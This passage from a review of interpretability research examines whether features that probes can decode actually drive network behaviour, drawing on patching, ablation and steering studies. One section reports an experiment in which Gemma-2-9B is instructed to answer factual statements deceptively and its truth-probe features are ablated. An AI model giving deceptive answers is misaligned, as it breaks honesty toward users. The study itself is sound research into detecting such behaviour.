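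Tanyel and Ayvaz found such excesses throughout their tests. On a film-review task in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, copying one learned direction just before the output moved the answer three times as far as replacing the entire input. Across fourteen models, they changed only the training goal, from producing the largest effect to matching the effect of the whole state, and most of the excess disappeared. Inside the networks, directions learned with the original goal produced effects even at some sites where copying the whole state had no significant effect.

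They recommend always reporting the effect of copying the whole state at the same place. This comparison detects the problem with the MLP direction in GPT-2 and the false positive with a and b, where copying the whole state changed nothing. It misses the swap along (1, 1, 0) in the copying network, which has the same effect as copying the whole state. It can also hide real use if two parts of a layer both carry a property and their effects cancel out. Makelov and colleagues considered this explanation for their MLP direction and thought it implausible, because such pairs would have to exist in nearly every MLP layer between two communicating components. The whole-state comparison seems the better default for testing whether a network uses a property in ordinary runs, since it involves no training and so can't produce an effect by searching for one.

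### What each result permits

| Result | Permitted conclusion | Remaining alternative |
|---|---|---|
| A probe beats its controls and the raw-input baseline | The property is decodable, and the network makes it easier to read | Nothing later in the network uses it |
| Projecting out a direction changes the output | The output depends on something along that direction | The edit removed a correlated property |
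| Projecting out a direction changes nothing | The network can manage without that direction on these inputs | It uses another copy, or later layers compensate |
| Copying a corrupted state into a clean run changes the output | Some difference between the two inputs is necessary there | The inputs differ in more than one property |
| Copying a clean state into a corrupted run restores the output | That state is sufficient, given the rest of the run | Earlier layers did the relevant work |
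| Steering changes the output | The direction can influence the output | The push exceeded anything in ordinary runs |
| Swaps along a learned direction match an algorithm | The edited network behaves as the algorithm predicts | The swap opened an idle pathway, or carried a different variable |

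## Experiments in which readable features did not drive behaviour

Researchers have studied image classifiers, small transformers trained on puzzles, and language models with billions of weights, and in each they have found features that a probe can read but the network appears not to use. The strength of this evidence depends mostly on what the researchers edited. Some replaced everything the network held for one token and saw no change in the output. Others removed a single direction found by a probe, or shifted the activations along it. An unchanged output is weaker evidence in these experiments, because the network may still use the feature through another direction.

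### Properties the task does not need

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) ran an early test of whether networks encode a property that can't help with their task. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, they trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Some networks saw only pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense could not help them choose an answer. Others saw the same number of ordinary pairs. The researchers then trained a probe to tell past-tense sentences from present-tense ones, where guessing would be right 50% of the time.

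In a network that reads a sentence word by word, the tense probe scored 78.4% when the network had been trained only on past-tense sentences and 80.4% when it had been trained normally. In a simpler network that adds up word vectors, the scores were 82.2% and 82.4%. Results were similar for probes that tested whether a sentence's subject or object was singular.

Much of this information came from the networks' starting word vectors, which had already been trained on other text. With random starting vectors, the tense probe scored only 60% to 64%. Even then, it did about as well on networks trained on past-tense pairs as on the others. In an artificial version of the task, a network compared the first letters of two strings, while the letter "c" appeared at random in half of the strings. A probe could still detect the "c" well above chance, though less well in smaller networks.

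Ravichander and colleagues did not edit any hidden states, so their experiment shows that networks encode more than their task requires, but leaves open whether the extra information affects their outputs. A network trained only on past-tense sentences might respond oddly to a present-tense one. Some present-tense sentences probably also got into the training data, since the automatic method for labelling tense agreed with the probe's labels only 89% of the time.

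Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022), in *Much Easier Said Than Done*, removed parts of four image classifiers (AlexNet, VGG16, MobileNetV2 and ResNet101). They sorted the units (individual numbers) in each layer into 16 groups of equal size, based on how much more a unit responds to one class of image, such as bookcases, than to others, and how active it is on average. They trained a probe on each group, then set the whole group to zero and counted how many places the right class fell in the network's ranking of possible answers.

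Probes did best on units that responded much more, or much less, to the class than to other images. Removing most groups of these units did little harm, but removing those that were both selective and highly active did the most. In one layer of AlexNet, removing that group lowered the rank of "bookcase" by nearly 300 places, while the largest drop for "junco", a small bird, was under 60. Other groups also mattered in ResNet101 and MobileNetV2.

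Comparing groups of equal size controls for the number of units removed, but setting a very active unit to zero is a larger change than zeroing one that is nearly inactive. Activity may therefore predict damage partly because of how the researchers removed the units.

### Copying everything a token holds

Copying a token's whole hidden state from another run avoids having to choose a direction. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, did this with a vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and treats each patch as a token. An extra token, CLS, gathers information for the final answer. Their 12-layer model counted one to ten black shapes on an empty background and made no mistakes on the test images.

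Suppose one image contains objects A and B, and a second contains only A. The model answers 2 for the first and 1 for the second. If A's hidden state describes only A, copying it from the first run into the second shouldn't change the count. But in the middle layers, this changed the answer from 1 to 2, and copying in the opposite direction changed it from 2 to 1.

| Token and layers | Probe accuracy for the count | Effect of copying the token |
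|---|---|---|
| Object, middle layers | Low but rising | Answer changes towards the other image's count |
| Object, final layers | Above 90% | None |
| CLS, middle layers | About 90% | None |
| CLS, final layers | About 90% or higher | Answer changes to the other image's count |

Huang and Chang found the same general pattern in 20 pairs of images. The result for object tokens in the final layers is good evidence that the model doesn't use the count they hold. The background tokens also held the count by then, but the model doesn't seem to have been reading it from them either, because copying the CLS token alone was enough to switch the answer while every other token still held the old count. Part of this follows from the design. A standard vision transformer calculates its answer from the CLS token, so what the object tokens hold after the last layer can't affect the answer.

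The claim that middle-layer object tokens affect the answer without containing a readable count is less secure. The dataset had only 750 training images, and each hidden state has 768 numbers, so the probes may have scored badly because they had too few examples. The copied tokens also did not transfer an exact count. When the source image had three objects and the other image had only one of them, a rectangle, copying the rectangle's state raised the answer from 1 to 2 but never to 3. The token may have indicated that other objects were present without encoding the total.

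Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, ran a similar test on a task with a known formula. They gave small transformers a number N, a base B and a digit position D, and trained them to output the digit in that position when N is written in base B:

digit = ⌊N / B^D⌋ mod B

The half-brackets mean rounding down, and "mod B" means the remainder after dividing by B. For N = 345, B = 12 and D = 1, 345/12 = 28.75 rounds down to 28, which leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 12. Three ten-layer networks averaged 99.83% on combinations of N and B that were not in their training data.

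Probes made the networks appear to follow the formula step by step. The table gives each probe's R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average.

| Quantity | Where the probe did best | R² | R² from N, B and D alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| B^D | Token for D, layer 0 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| N/B^D | Token for D, layer 2 | 0.96 | 0.50 |
| ⌊N/B^D⌋ | Token for D, layer 2 | 0.96 | 0.50 |
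| Final digit | Output token, layer 9 | 0.94 | 0.33 |

These quantities were clearly more readable from the hidden states than from the raw inputs, but some were almost as readable in networks with random weights. For the quotients, training closed at most a third of the gap between the untrained score and a perfect one.

Through attention, each token in a transformer takes in a weighted mix of information from other tokens. Darade and Thorat replaced what the output tokens took in from the D token with the corresponding information from another run. If the D token passed on a quotient, using a run with a different N or B should have changed the answer, but it never did. When the other run had a different D, the networks gave that run's answer 99.84% of the time and never gave the original one.

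This result is convincing because the change in D shows that the edit could alter the answer when it carried something the network uses. The D token holds readable quotients but passes on only the digit position. The timing also fits, since blocking the outputs from reading the D token in layers 4 to 9 left accuracy at 99.75%, while blocking this in layers 1 to 9 reduced accuracy to 35%.

The networks might still calculate quotients somewhere else. Darade and Thorat searched for the connections that matter most, and a network with only about a fifth of its connections still got 93.4% of answers right. In this reduced network, N, B and D travelled mostly separately until they reached the output tokens. The researchers did not work out how they are combined there, so the experiment rules out one way of computing the formula but leaves open whether its steps occur at the end.

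### Removing a probe's directions

Bracket matching is another task in which researchers know exactly what a network might track. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained two-layer transformers on balanced strings with up to 40 kinds of bracket. After `([{`, for example, the only bracket that can close is `}`, because `{` is the most recent bracket still open, which programmers call the top of the stack. The researchers looked in the network for the top of the stack, the depth of nesting, and the distance between two brackets in the nesting structure.

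In the main network, whose hidden states have 64 numbers, a probe identified the top of the stack every time. The depth probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.67 with the true values. For distance, the correlation was only 0.35 and the predictions were less accurate than always guessing the average, so distance was barely readable.

The researchers then removed the distance probe's directions from the hidden state and compared the damage with that from removing the same number of random directions. They measured accuracy on closing brackets at least ten positions from their matching opening brackets.

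| Directions removed, out of 64 | Accuracy lost, probe's directions | Accuracy lost, random directions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0 points | 19.7 points |
| 8 | 1.5 points | 48.5 points |
| 16 | 31.6 points | 62.5 points |
| 32 | 45.8 points | 75.1 points |

Removing the depth directions did not lower performance in four networks trained on harder versions of the task. In the same networks, blocking attention from each closing bracket to the top of the stack lowered performance by 96.7 points, compared with 1.4 for blocking a random connection. Sharma and colleagues conclude that predictions depend much more on this connection than on the depth and distance directions.

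The evidence for the connection is strong, but the evidence against depth is weaker than it appears, because the accuracy measure doesn't cover the predictions that require depth. A network needs only the top of the stack to choose the right closing bracket. It needs depth to predict whether the string can end, which is possible only at depth zero, and whether another bracket can open, which is possible only below the maximum depth.

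The test also nearly missed a property that the network does use. Removing the direction for the top of the stack from the hidden state did much less damage than blocking attention, even though the probe had read that direction perfectly. This is probably because the hidden state was edited late in the network, after attention had already fetched the right bracket. A null result for depth at the same place is therefore only weak evidence that earlier steps do not use depth.

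Sharma and colleagues also tested an earlier step by removing the probe's directions from the vectors that determine where attention goes. With eight directions removed, the share of attention on the right bracket fell by 0.78. They take this as a sign that attention uses the directions after all. But they compared this drop with the weak effect on the hidden state, not with the effect of removing random directions. Removing eight random directions had done a lot of damage in the earlier test, so it is hard to say whether these particular directions matter.

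They also trained four networks to match verbs to subjects in simple English sentences with distracting phrases in between. Blocking attention from the verb to the subject in the second layer reduced three networks to chance accuracy, while the fourth also relied on the first layer. They report only probe results for the number of distracting phrases, which is readable but not needed for this task.

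The Hierarchical Reasoning Model gives a similar result on harder puzzles. This network has 27 million weights and repeatedly updates two hidden states, a low-level one often and a high-level one less often. Rodrigues and Kang (2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, ran it for 16 rounds on mazes, difficult Sudokus, and ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from pairs of coloured grids.

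By the last round, a probe on the high-level state predicted whether a Sudoku digit was repeated in its row (88.3% accuracy), whether a maze solution was a valid path (95.7%), and whether a cell in an ARC-AGI-2 grid was correct (91.6%). Some of the probe scores are close to what a constant answer would get. The model's final maze solutions are valid about 93% of the time, so always answering "valid" would score about 93% on mazes in those proportions. Similarly, the model gets about 82% of Sudoku cells right, and the probe for whether a cell was correct scored 82.5%.

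On Sudoku and mazes, removing a probe's direction had a small effect, comparable to removing a random one. Setting the entire high-level state to zero in every round did much more damage, lowering cell accuracy on Sudoku by 19.3 points and the share of valid maze paths by 32.5 points. Rodrigues and Kang did not remove probe directions on ARC-AGI-2, because its tasks differ too much for the effects to be easy to interpret, so the probes there show only that the information is readable.

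The model clearly uses its high-level state, but each edit removed only one of the state's 512 directions. For some maze properties, such as whether a cell is near the goal, probes trained with different random seeds found almost unrelated directions, with accuracies of about 78% to 85%. If a property can be read from many directions, removing one of them is a poor test of whether the network needs that property.

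### Which part of a probe's direction matters

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild each hidden state as a sum of a few directions, called features, chosen from thousands. Researchers hope that these features are more meaningful than the hidden state's individual numbers.

Rodrigues and Kang trained sparse autoencoders on the puzzle model, then removed the 50 most active features. Cell accuracy on Sudoku fell by 3.6 points, compared with 3.4 when they removed 50 random features. The share of valid maze paths fell by 3.0 points without the most active features and by 3.4 without the random ones. On ARC-AGI-2, both removals raised accuracy by 1.3 points. Activity was therefore a poor predictor of a feature's importance in these tests. The experiment didn't test whether the model uses readable features, because Rodrigues and Kang chose features by activity, not by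 what a probe could read.

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) gave the language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct factual statements and told it to answer "True" or "False" deceptively. A truth probe on layer 20 separated true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.98. Projecting out the probe's whole direction changed 18.1% of the answers, so this direction does affect behaviour. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to break this direction into features and find which ones were responsible.

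The researchers ranked all 16,384 features first by how closely each feature's direction lines up with the probe's, then by how much a small change to the feature would move the model's answer. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both lists. The researchers called features near the top of both lists "shared", and compared them with features near the top of only the first list and with random ones. They also separately selected the features that contributed most to the probe's reading on the statements, a measure that takes account of how active each feature is. The table compares sets of 16 features.

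| What they removed | Answers changed | Relative shift in the probe's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Features that contribute most to the probe's reading | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| Shared features | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Features best aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Features to which the answer is most sensitive | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random features | 0.8% | 0.00 |

Removing the shared features changed twice as many answers as removing the best-aligned ones, but moved the probe's reading much less. Removing a larger set of 54 shared features changed 27% of answers. The size of the edit doesn't explain the difference, since removing the best-aligned features took away 13.9% of the hidden state's length and removing the shared ones only 5.7%. The gap was narrower when the researchers ranked features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half. Removing shared features then changed 12.2%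 of answers, and removing features only on the probe's list changed 8.5%.

Tiwari and colleagues present this as a split between features that the probe reads and features that drive behaviour, but the first row of the table complicates that account. The researchers chose the features in that row to reproduce the probe's reading, without using the model's answers, and removing them had the largest effect on both the reading and the answers. The probe was therefore a fairly good guide to what the model uses. It was misleading to judge features by their directions alone and ignore how active they were. Activity also mattered in the image classifiers that Hayne and colleagues studied.

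In a test on 800 statements, removing 16 shared features changed 90 answers but did not make them more honest. Of those answers, 86 went from "True" to "False", and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. The features seem to push the model towards saying "True", whether or not the statement is true.

### Readable early in training, but hard to steer

Most of these experiments used finished networks, but Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, studied the Pythia language models during training, using copies their developers had saved and released. Xun tested six model sizes, from 160 million to 12 billion weights, at eight points between step 1,000 and step 143,000. At each point, Xun used four kinds of task to measure how well a probe could read the target property, how well the model's own output identified the right answer, and whether adding the probe's direction to the hidden state moved the answer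 more than adding random directions did.

By step 1,000, less than 1% of the way through training, the probes already had an AUROC of at least 0.990 at every size. The models' own answers improved much later. In the largest model, the AUROC of the output rose from 0.52, close to guessing, to 0.91 at the last step. Steering hardly worked at any stage. In 43 of the 48 combinations of model and training step, its effect was within the range Xun set for random directions. In four of the five exceptions, all within the first 2,000 steps, steering moved the answer the wrong way. It helped only in the 12-billion-weight model at step 8,000, and that effect was gone by step 16,000.

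The results don't show that the representations ever became reliably causal, although the paper's subtitle says they become readable "before they become causal". No model responded significantly at the end of training. With 48 comparisons, chance would put about two outside the range, so the one helpful result could easily be luck. Xun accepts that it may be noise and draws no conclusion about timing from it.

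The failure of steering is only weak evidence that the models didn't use the property, because Xun pushed along one direction at one layer. A property that is almost perfectly readable so early may also be readable directly from the prompt, for instance from a particular word. A probe on the raw input would test this. The size of the push is less of a concern. In the largest model, the typical extent of a hidden state along the probe's direction grew from 0.04 to 2.16, so a push of length 1 went from about 25 times that extent to less than half of it. But Xun also tried other strengths and found no response in the combinations where steering had failed.

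Xun attributes the results to the representation growing up to 57-fold while the effect of steering stayed below 0.11% of its size. This percentage is hard to interpret because it is a change in the model's answer score divided by a length in the space of hidden states. The representation may have grown partly because hidden states got larger in every direction. A repeat on two sizes of another model, OLMo-2, gave a similar but weaker pattern.

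*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) reports a related trend in Pythia. It compares a probe on the whole hidden state with one limited to directions that strongly affect the output. The whole-state probe came to outperform the limited one during training at all five usable sizes. The models may be storing increasing amounts of information where their output doesn't depend on it, but the paper cautions that the gap might instead reflect changes in how well a probe works on a reduced state. At the two smallest sizes, the whole-state probe didn't reliably read the information.

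Larger and more recent models also differ in how well they respond to steering. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (Jung, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,000 stories written by four models with 24 to 32 billion weights. In all four, a probe could predict the type of the next event, such as whether it would change a relationship between characters, better than a guess based on how often each type occurs. The probes did best on Gemma-4-31B. Yet in a pilot with 30 stories per condition, steering along the direction for social events did not reliably control Gemma's stories, while the same method worked on OLMo-3.1-32B.

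In a larger test, OLMo wrote more social events when Jung and colleagues pushed it one way along the direction and fewer when they pushed it the other way. But the pushes were 16 and 32 times the direction's natural spread, so the results don't show that OLMo relies on the direction when writing normally.

### A board that the network does use

The best-known contrary case is Othello-GPT, a transformer described in *Emergent World Representations* (2022). It learned to predict the next move in a game of Othello from a list of earlier moves, without being given the rules or shown a board. In Othello, players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. A legal move traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. One version of Othello-GPT was trained on games of random legal moves, so it had to learn which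 moves are allowed but didn't have to learn which ones are good.

The researchers trained nonlinear probes to read the contents of each square from the hidden state. They then edited the hidden state so that the probes read a different board, for example one with a single disc flipped, and let the network continue. The predicted moves changed to fit the edited board, rather than just getting worse as they might after any damaging edit.

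*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found a simpler way to read and edit the same board. Linear probes read it well if they classify each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the viewpoint of the player about to move. Adding a multiple of the corresponding direction to the network's activations changes its moves.

The choice of labels matters because a disc is black if it is "mine" on black's turn or "yours" on white's turn. A linear probe can't combine "mine or yours" with whose turn it is, just as it can't compute whether two binary inputs are equal from those inputs alone. A researcher who used linear probes to look only for black and white could have missed a representation that the network uses at every move.

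Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, extended the readability result to seven language models that they trained on Othello, including GPT-2, Mistral and LLaMA-2. They recovered the board with up to 99% accuracy by a method that needs no labelled examples. They describe this as considerably stronger evidence that such models learn the board. The finding therefore isn't peculiar to one network, but the evidence that a network uses its board still comes from the edits.

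The information Othello-GPT stored was also more useful for its task than the information most of the other networks stored. The legal moves in Othello depend on the whole board, whereas the correct closing bracket doesn't depend on nesting depth, and judgements about past-tense sentences don't depend on tense.

### How the results compare

The clearest cases of unused information are the object tokens in the final layers of the counting model and the quotients in the base-digit networks. In both, the researchers replaced this information and the answer did not change. The answer did change when they made a similar edit, which copied the CLS token in the counting model and used a run with a different D in the base-digit networks. Each result applies only to the part of the network that the researchers edited.

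The less active selective units in the image classifiers and the features best aligned with Gemma's truth probe were only weakly used. Removing them had some effect, but less than removing other groups of the same size.

The results for brackets, the puzzle model, Pythia and Gemma's stories show only that the tested direction, or small set of directions, did not drive the measured behaviour. The network may not use the property at all, or it may use it at another layer, along another direction or for another output.

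| Network | Readable property | Effect of the edit | Comparison | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence-pair networks | Tense, 78–83% | No edit | 80–83% after ordinary training | Not needed, use untested |
| Image classifiers | Image class, from selective units | Little harm from quieter units | Up to about 300 places lost from active ones | Weak use |
| Counting model, final object tokens | Count, above 90% | Answer unchanged | Copying CLS changes it | No use |
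| Base-digit networks, D token | Quotients, R² 0.96 | Answer unchanged for a new N or B | New D changes 99.84% to the other run's answer | No use on this route |
| Bracket networks | Depth, correlation 0.67 | No accuracy lost | Blocking attention costs 96.7 points | Wrong handle |
| Bracket networks | Distance, correlation 0.35 | 1.5 points lost for 8 directions | 48.5 points for random directions | Wrong handle |
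| Puzzle model, Sudoku and mazes | Rule violations and valid paths, 88–96% | Small | About the same for random directions | Wrong handle |
| Gemma-2-9B, features best aligned with truth probe | Truth, AUROC 0.98 for the whole probe | 6.1% of answers changed | 0.8% random, 18.1% whole direction | Weak use |
| Pythia, 160M to 12B | Task property, AUROC at least 0.99 | No clear effect in 43 of 48 cases | Random directions | Wrong handle |
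| Gemma-4-31B, stories | Next event type, above base rate | No reliable control | OLMo responds to very large pushes | Wrong handle |
| Othello-GPT | Contents of the board | Moves fit the edited board | Moves before the edit | Used |

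## Why training leaves unused features in a network

AI assistants may leave unused code behind through imitation or repeated editing, but a neural network can keep unused features for the simpler reason that training doesn't push it to remove them. Gradient descent, the usual training method, calculates each weight's gradient, which is the rate at which the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. It then moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. If the network computes a property of the input that has no effect on the output, that property has no effect on the loss either, so removing it would not lower the loss.

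### Why ignored information survives

Suppose the film-review network calculates a score s = a + v·b, where a is the tone of the review, b is its length and v is a weight. The correct answer y is 1 or −1, and the loss is ½(s − y)². Writing e for the error s − y, the two gradients that matter are

gradient for v = e·b

gradient for b = e·v

The second gradient passes back through b to the earlier weights that produce it. If v is zero, this gradient is zero and does not change how the network calculates length. If length is also unrelated to the errors, the first gradient averages zero, so v stays at zero. If v starts at a nonzero value, length adds noise to the score, and training shrinks v and may shrink b as well. But the second gradient fades as v approaches zero, usually well before b has disappeared.

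Transformers preserve information particularly easily because each layer adds to the hidden state, so a later layer can erase something only by adding its exact opposite. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (Saurez, Lee and Har, 2026) offers a reason why a linear probe can so often read what remains. The model's attention and final output step read the hidden state through linear maps, and a linear map can pick up a feature in every context only if the feature always lies along the same directions. A probe can then read the feature along those directions, even at a token where nothing uses it.

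Much of this follows from what it means to read something linearly, but Saurez and colleagues also tested it. They trained a small transformer on modular division and replaced its linear output step with a nonlinear one. The model got about 95% of answers right, while a linear probe got about 20%. With other random seeds, the model learned a more regular solution and the probe succeeded. The argument covers only features that some part of the model reads linearly. A feature that nothing reads may be easy to decode just because it was easy to decode from the input.

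Early evidence that networks retain information their task doesn't require came from image classifiers. In *What shapes feature representations?* (2020), Hermann and Lampinen used pictures of a large letter made up of many copies of a small one. A linear decoder could identify either letter from an untrained network's hidden states more than 60% of the time, compared with 4.3% for guessing. After the network was trained to classify one of the letters, the other could be decoded less accurately than before, but still better than chance.

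Training removes some of the information a network doesn't need. One possible reason is weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at every step, whether or not they affect the output. Hermann and Lampinen used weight decay, and they also made some of the later layers very narrow, which leaves less room for extra information. They did not test whether either of these caused the removal.

Unused features are less likely to remain decodable if the network has to compute them. In another experiment, the input was 32 binary digits, half of which carried an easy feature and half a hard one that no linear decoder can read from the input. The hard feature matched the correct label 90% of the time, but the network relied on the easy one even when it matched only 80% of the time. The hard feature was reliably decodable only when the network used it, while single input digits remained about 80%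 decodable even when they were irrelevant. The title of a 2024 follow-up, *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, lists further influences on what a network represents.

### Three routes for the learning signal

Language models often compute features that don't help predict the next token, although from the results so far one would expect such features never to form. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) explains where the learning signal for these features comes from. The paper defines a feature as useless for the next token if an optimal predictor of that token could do without it.

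In "The keys to the old cabinet are rusty", the fact that "keys" is plural does little to help the model predict "to". It does help later, when the model has to choose "are" over "is". During training the model makes a prediction at every token, and the total loss is the sum of the losses Lⱼ for all of them. To trace the signal for the hidden state at one token i and one layer, Rofin and colleagues calculate the gradients twice, once normally and once treating that hidden state as a fixed constant. If ∇ stands for the gradients of all the weights, the three routes are

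direct = ∇Lᵢ − ∇Lᵢ(fixed)

pre-cached = the sum of ∇Lⱼ − ∇Lⱼ(fixed) over all other tokens j

shared = the sum of ∇Lⱼ(fixed) over all tokens j

The direct signal comes from predicting the next token, "to" in the example. The pre-cached signal comes from later predictions, because later tokens can read the hidden state of "keys" through attention. The shared signal reaches the weights without passing through that hidden state, because a transformer applies the same weights at every token. Sentences such as "The keys are rusty" train the model to detect plurals because this helps predict the next word, "are", and the same weights then detect the plural in "The keys to". The three signals add up to the full gradient.

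A model with a single weight θ and two tokens shows the effect. Let the inputs be x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 2, and the hidden states r₁ = θx₁ and r₂ = θx₂. The prediction at the first token does not use r₁. The prediction at the second is r₁ + r₂, and the correct answer is 3. With the squared loss from before and θ starting at zero, the error is −3. For r₁, the direct signal is 0, the pre-cached signal is −3 × 1 = −3, and the shared signal is −3 × 2 = −6. The total is −9, so training raises θ, and r₁ begins to carry x₁ even though the first prediction does not use it. A feature that also helped the first prediction would have a direct signal too, and would usually be learned better.

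In this example the second token reads r₁, so the feature is useless only for the next prediction. But if the second prediction were r₂ alone, the shared signal would still be −6. Training would still raise θ, and nothing would read r₁. The shared route can therefore produce features that the model never uses, whereas the pre-cached route produces features that it uses later.

The shared route may also explain why the counting model's object tokens held a readable count in the final layers without affecting the answer. The layers that write the count into the CLS token process the object tokens with the same weights. Nobody has tested this explanation on that model.

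### Blocking the routes

Rofin and colleagues tested the account by training models with some routes blocked. Myopic training blocks the pre-cached route by stopping gradients from passing back through attention to earlier tokens. Untied training limits the shared route by using one set of weights for the first part of the sequence and another for the rest. In the two-token example, myopic training would leave a signal of −6, and untied training would leave −3 for the first token's weight. Using both methods together would leave no signal, and r₁ would stay empty.

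In the first task, each sequence began with ten random tokens, followed by ten chosen from those that had been most common. Tracking the most common token does not help during the random part, but probes could still identify it there. The probes worked least well on models with both routes blocked, and unblocking either route improved their results.

A second task required the model to find the tokens that had most often followed "A". A first layer has to mark each token that comes after an "A" so that a second layer can look up the marks later. Myopic models got 76% of the answers right, while models with the pre-cached route got 99% to 100%. If the marks don't improve any immediate prediction, the model can learn to make them only from their effect on later predictions.

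The researchers then trained a six-layer model on random legal Othello moves. They counted a square as useful for the next move if flipping its disc would change which moves are legal. After fitting probes to the finished model, they repeated the training run exactly and measured how much each route moved the probes' readings towards their final values. The table gives 95% confidence intervals, and a positive number means the route helped to build the feature.

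| Route | Useful squares | Useless squares |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Pre-cached | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Shared | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |
| All three | 12.14 to 19.05 | 4.42 to 10.07 |

For useless squares, the direct route made no clear contribution, but the other two did. Most of the signal seems to have come from shared weights. Probes also read useless squares less accurately than useful ones at every layer, as the account predicts. The measurements cover 16 central squares and come from a single training run. Because there was only one run, the intervals don't show how much the results would vary between runs.

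In small language models trained on children's stories, blocking the pre-cached route raised the loss from 2.53 to 3.29, so the models needed it. Blocking it made little difference to how well probes could detect parts of speech and grammatical relations, which help predict the next word anyway. The exception was a token's position in the story, which depended more on the pre-cached route than on the direct one in the middle layers.

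### Which features of Gemma 2 serve later tokens

Repeating the training of a large model to measure these routes would be very expensive. For Gemma 2, a Google model with about 2 billion weights, Rofin and colleagues instead removed one feature at a time from the finished model and compared the effects on nearby and later predictions. They took the features from a sparse autoencoder and ranked them by

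Q = total change in later predictions / change in the next prediction

A high Q suggests that a feature is pre-cached, and a low Q suggests that it is direct. Nine of the ten features with the highest Q concerned programming or software, and the top one responded to definitions of classes and methods. This makes sense because a definition at the start of a block of code affects what can appear many tokens later. Steering the model along high-Q features also made it write more code and punctuation.

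But at least five of the ten features with the lowest Q also concerned code, including one for HTML that loads scripts and stylesheets. Code features are common at both ends of the ranking, so a feature's subject alone is not a reliable sign of its route. Extreme values of Q also need careful interpretation, because Q becomes enormous whenever the change in the next prediction is close to zero. And the ranking describes the finished model, so it may not reflect how the features arose during training.

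The ranking also leaves out the features most relevant to idleness. The researchers started with 16,384 features and dropped those whose removal barely changed any of the predictions they measured, which left 14,565. The dropped 11% might be idle, or might affect only predictions further ahead or in other texts.

### When a misleading clue gets most of the weight

Networks can also learn a useful feature and then give it too little weight, because something else in the training data predicts the answer more easily. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) studied this with Waterbirds, a set of pictures of land birds and water birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. They varied how often the background matched the bird during training, then tested the networks on all four combinations of bird and background.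 The table shows accuracy on the worst combination, and on the worse of the two bird types when a plain grey background replaced the scenery.

| Matching backgrounds in training | With scenery | On grey |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

Even the network trained without any mismatched backgrounds could distinguish the birds when the background was removed. Kirichenko and colleagues then retrained only the last layer, using a small dataset with equal numbers of each combination of bird and background. In their main comparison, accuracy on the worst combination rose from 74.9% to 92.9%. Average accuracy, weighted towards the common combinations, fell from 98.1% to 94.2% because the background no longer helped as much.

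These networks had been pretrained on a large general collection of photographs, so they may already have had good bird features. The researchers got similar results without pretraining. They used pictures of a handwritten digit above an item of clothing, where the digit always matched the label in training. The network scored 0% on the worst combination of digit and clothing, but a new last layer could still classify the clothing with high accuracy. The new layer worked less well when the lower half showed a car or a truck, which is harder to recognise. Hermann and Lampinen's hard feature, which disappeared when the network didn't use it, seems to be a more extreme case of the same limit.

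The Waterbirds network underuses information about the bird, but it must use some of it to score 73.8% on the worst combination. The digit-and-clothing network comes closer to making no use of a feature it represents.

Later work supports the main finding but shows that retraining the last layer is less thorough than the 2022 title suggests. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) applied the method to photographs of skin lesions, some of which included a patch that the network had learned to associate with harmless lesions. Accuracy on malignant lesions without a patch rose from 64.38% to 85.84%, but accuracy on harmless lesions without a patch dropped, and the paper casts doubt on whether retraining removes all the unwanted features.

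Chew and Wang (2026), in *Deep Attention Reweighting*, measured this with pictures that each contained a digit and a photograph. They swapped the digit or the photograph for one from another picture and recorded how much the output changed. In the original network, the photograph accounted for 69.9% of the combined effect. Retraining the last layer raised this to 81.6%, while a network trained on pictures where the digit didn't help reached 95.6%. The network responds to the digit and the photograph at different places in the image, but it averages over all places before the last layer, so each number that layer receives mixes the two. When Chew and Wang replaced the averaging with a trainable step, the photograph's share rose to 95.2%.

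In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) asked why the method works. They first suspected neural collapse, in which every training example of a class ends up with nearly the same hidden state. This would erase differences within a class, such as the background behind a bird. They found no sign of neural collapse in four standard datasets within the usual length of training. The benefit came mainly from the data used for retraining. If mismatched examples were as rare in that data as in the original training set, the new last layer was no better than the old one.

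### One feature, several readers

All of these experiments changed the network's weights, but a feature can also go from unused to used while the weights stay the same. Shu (2026), in *How Do Deep Networks Encode and Selectively Use Information?*, studied this in finished vision and language models. To a first approximation, the effect of a small change in the input is

effect = g₁d₁ + g₂d₂ + …

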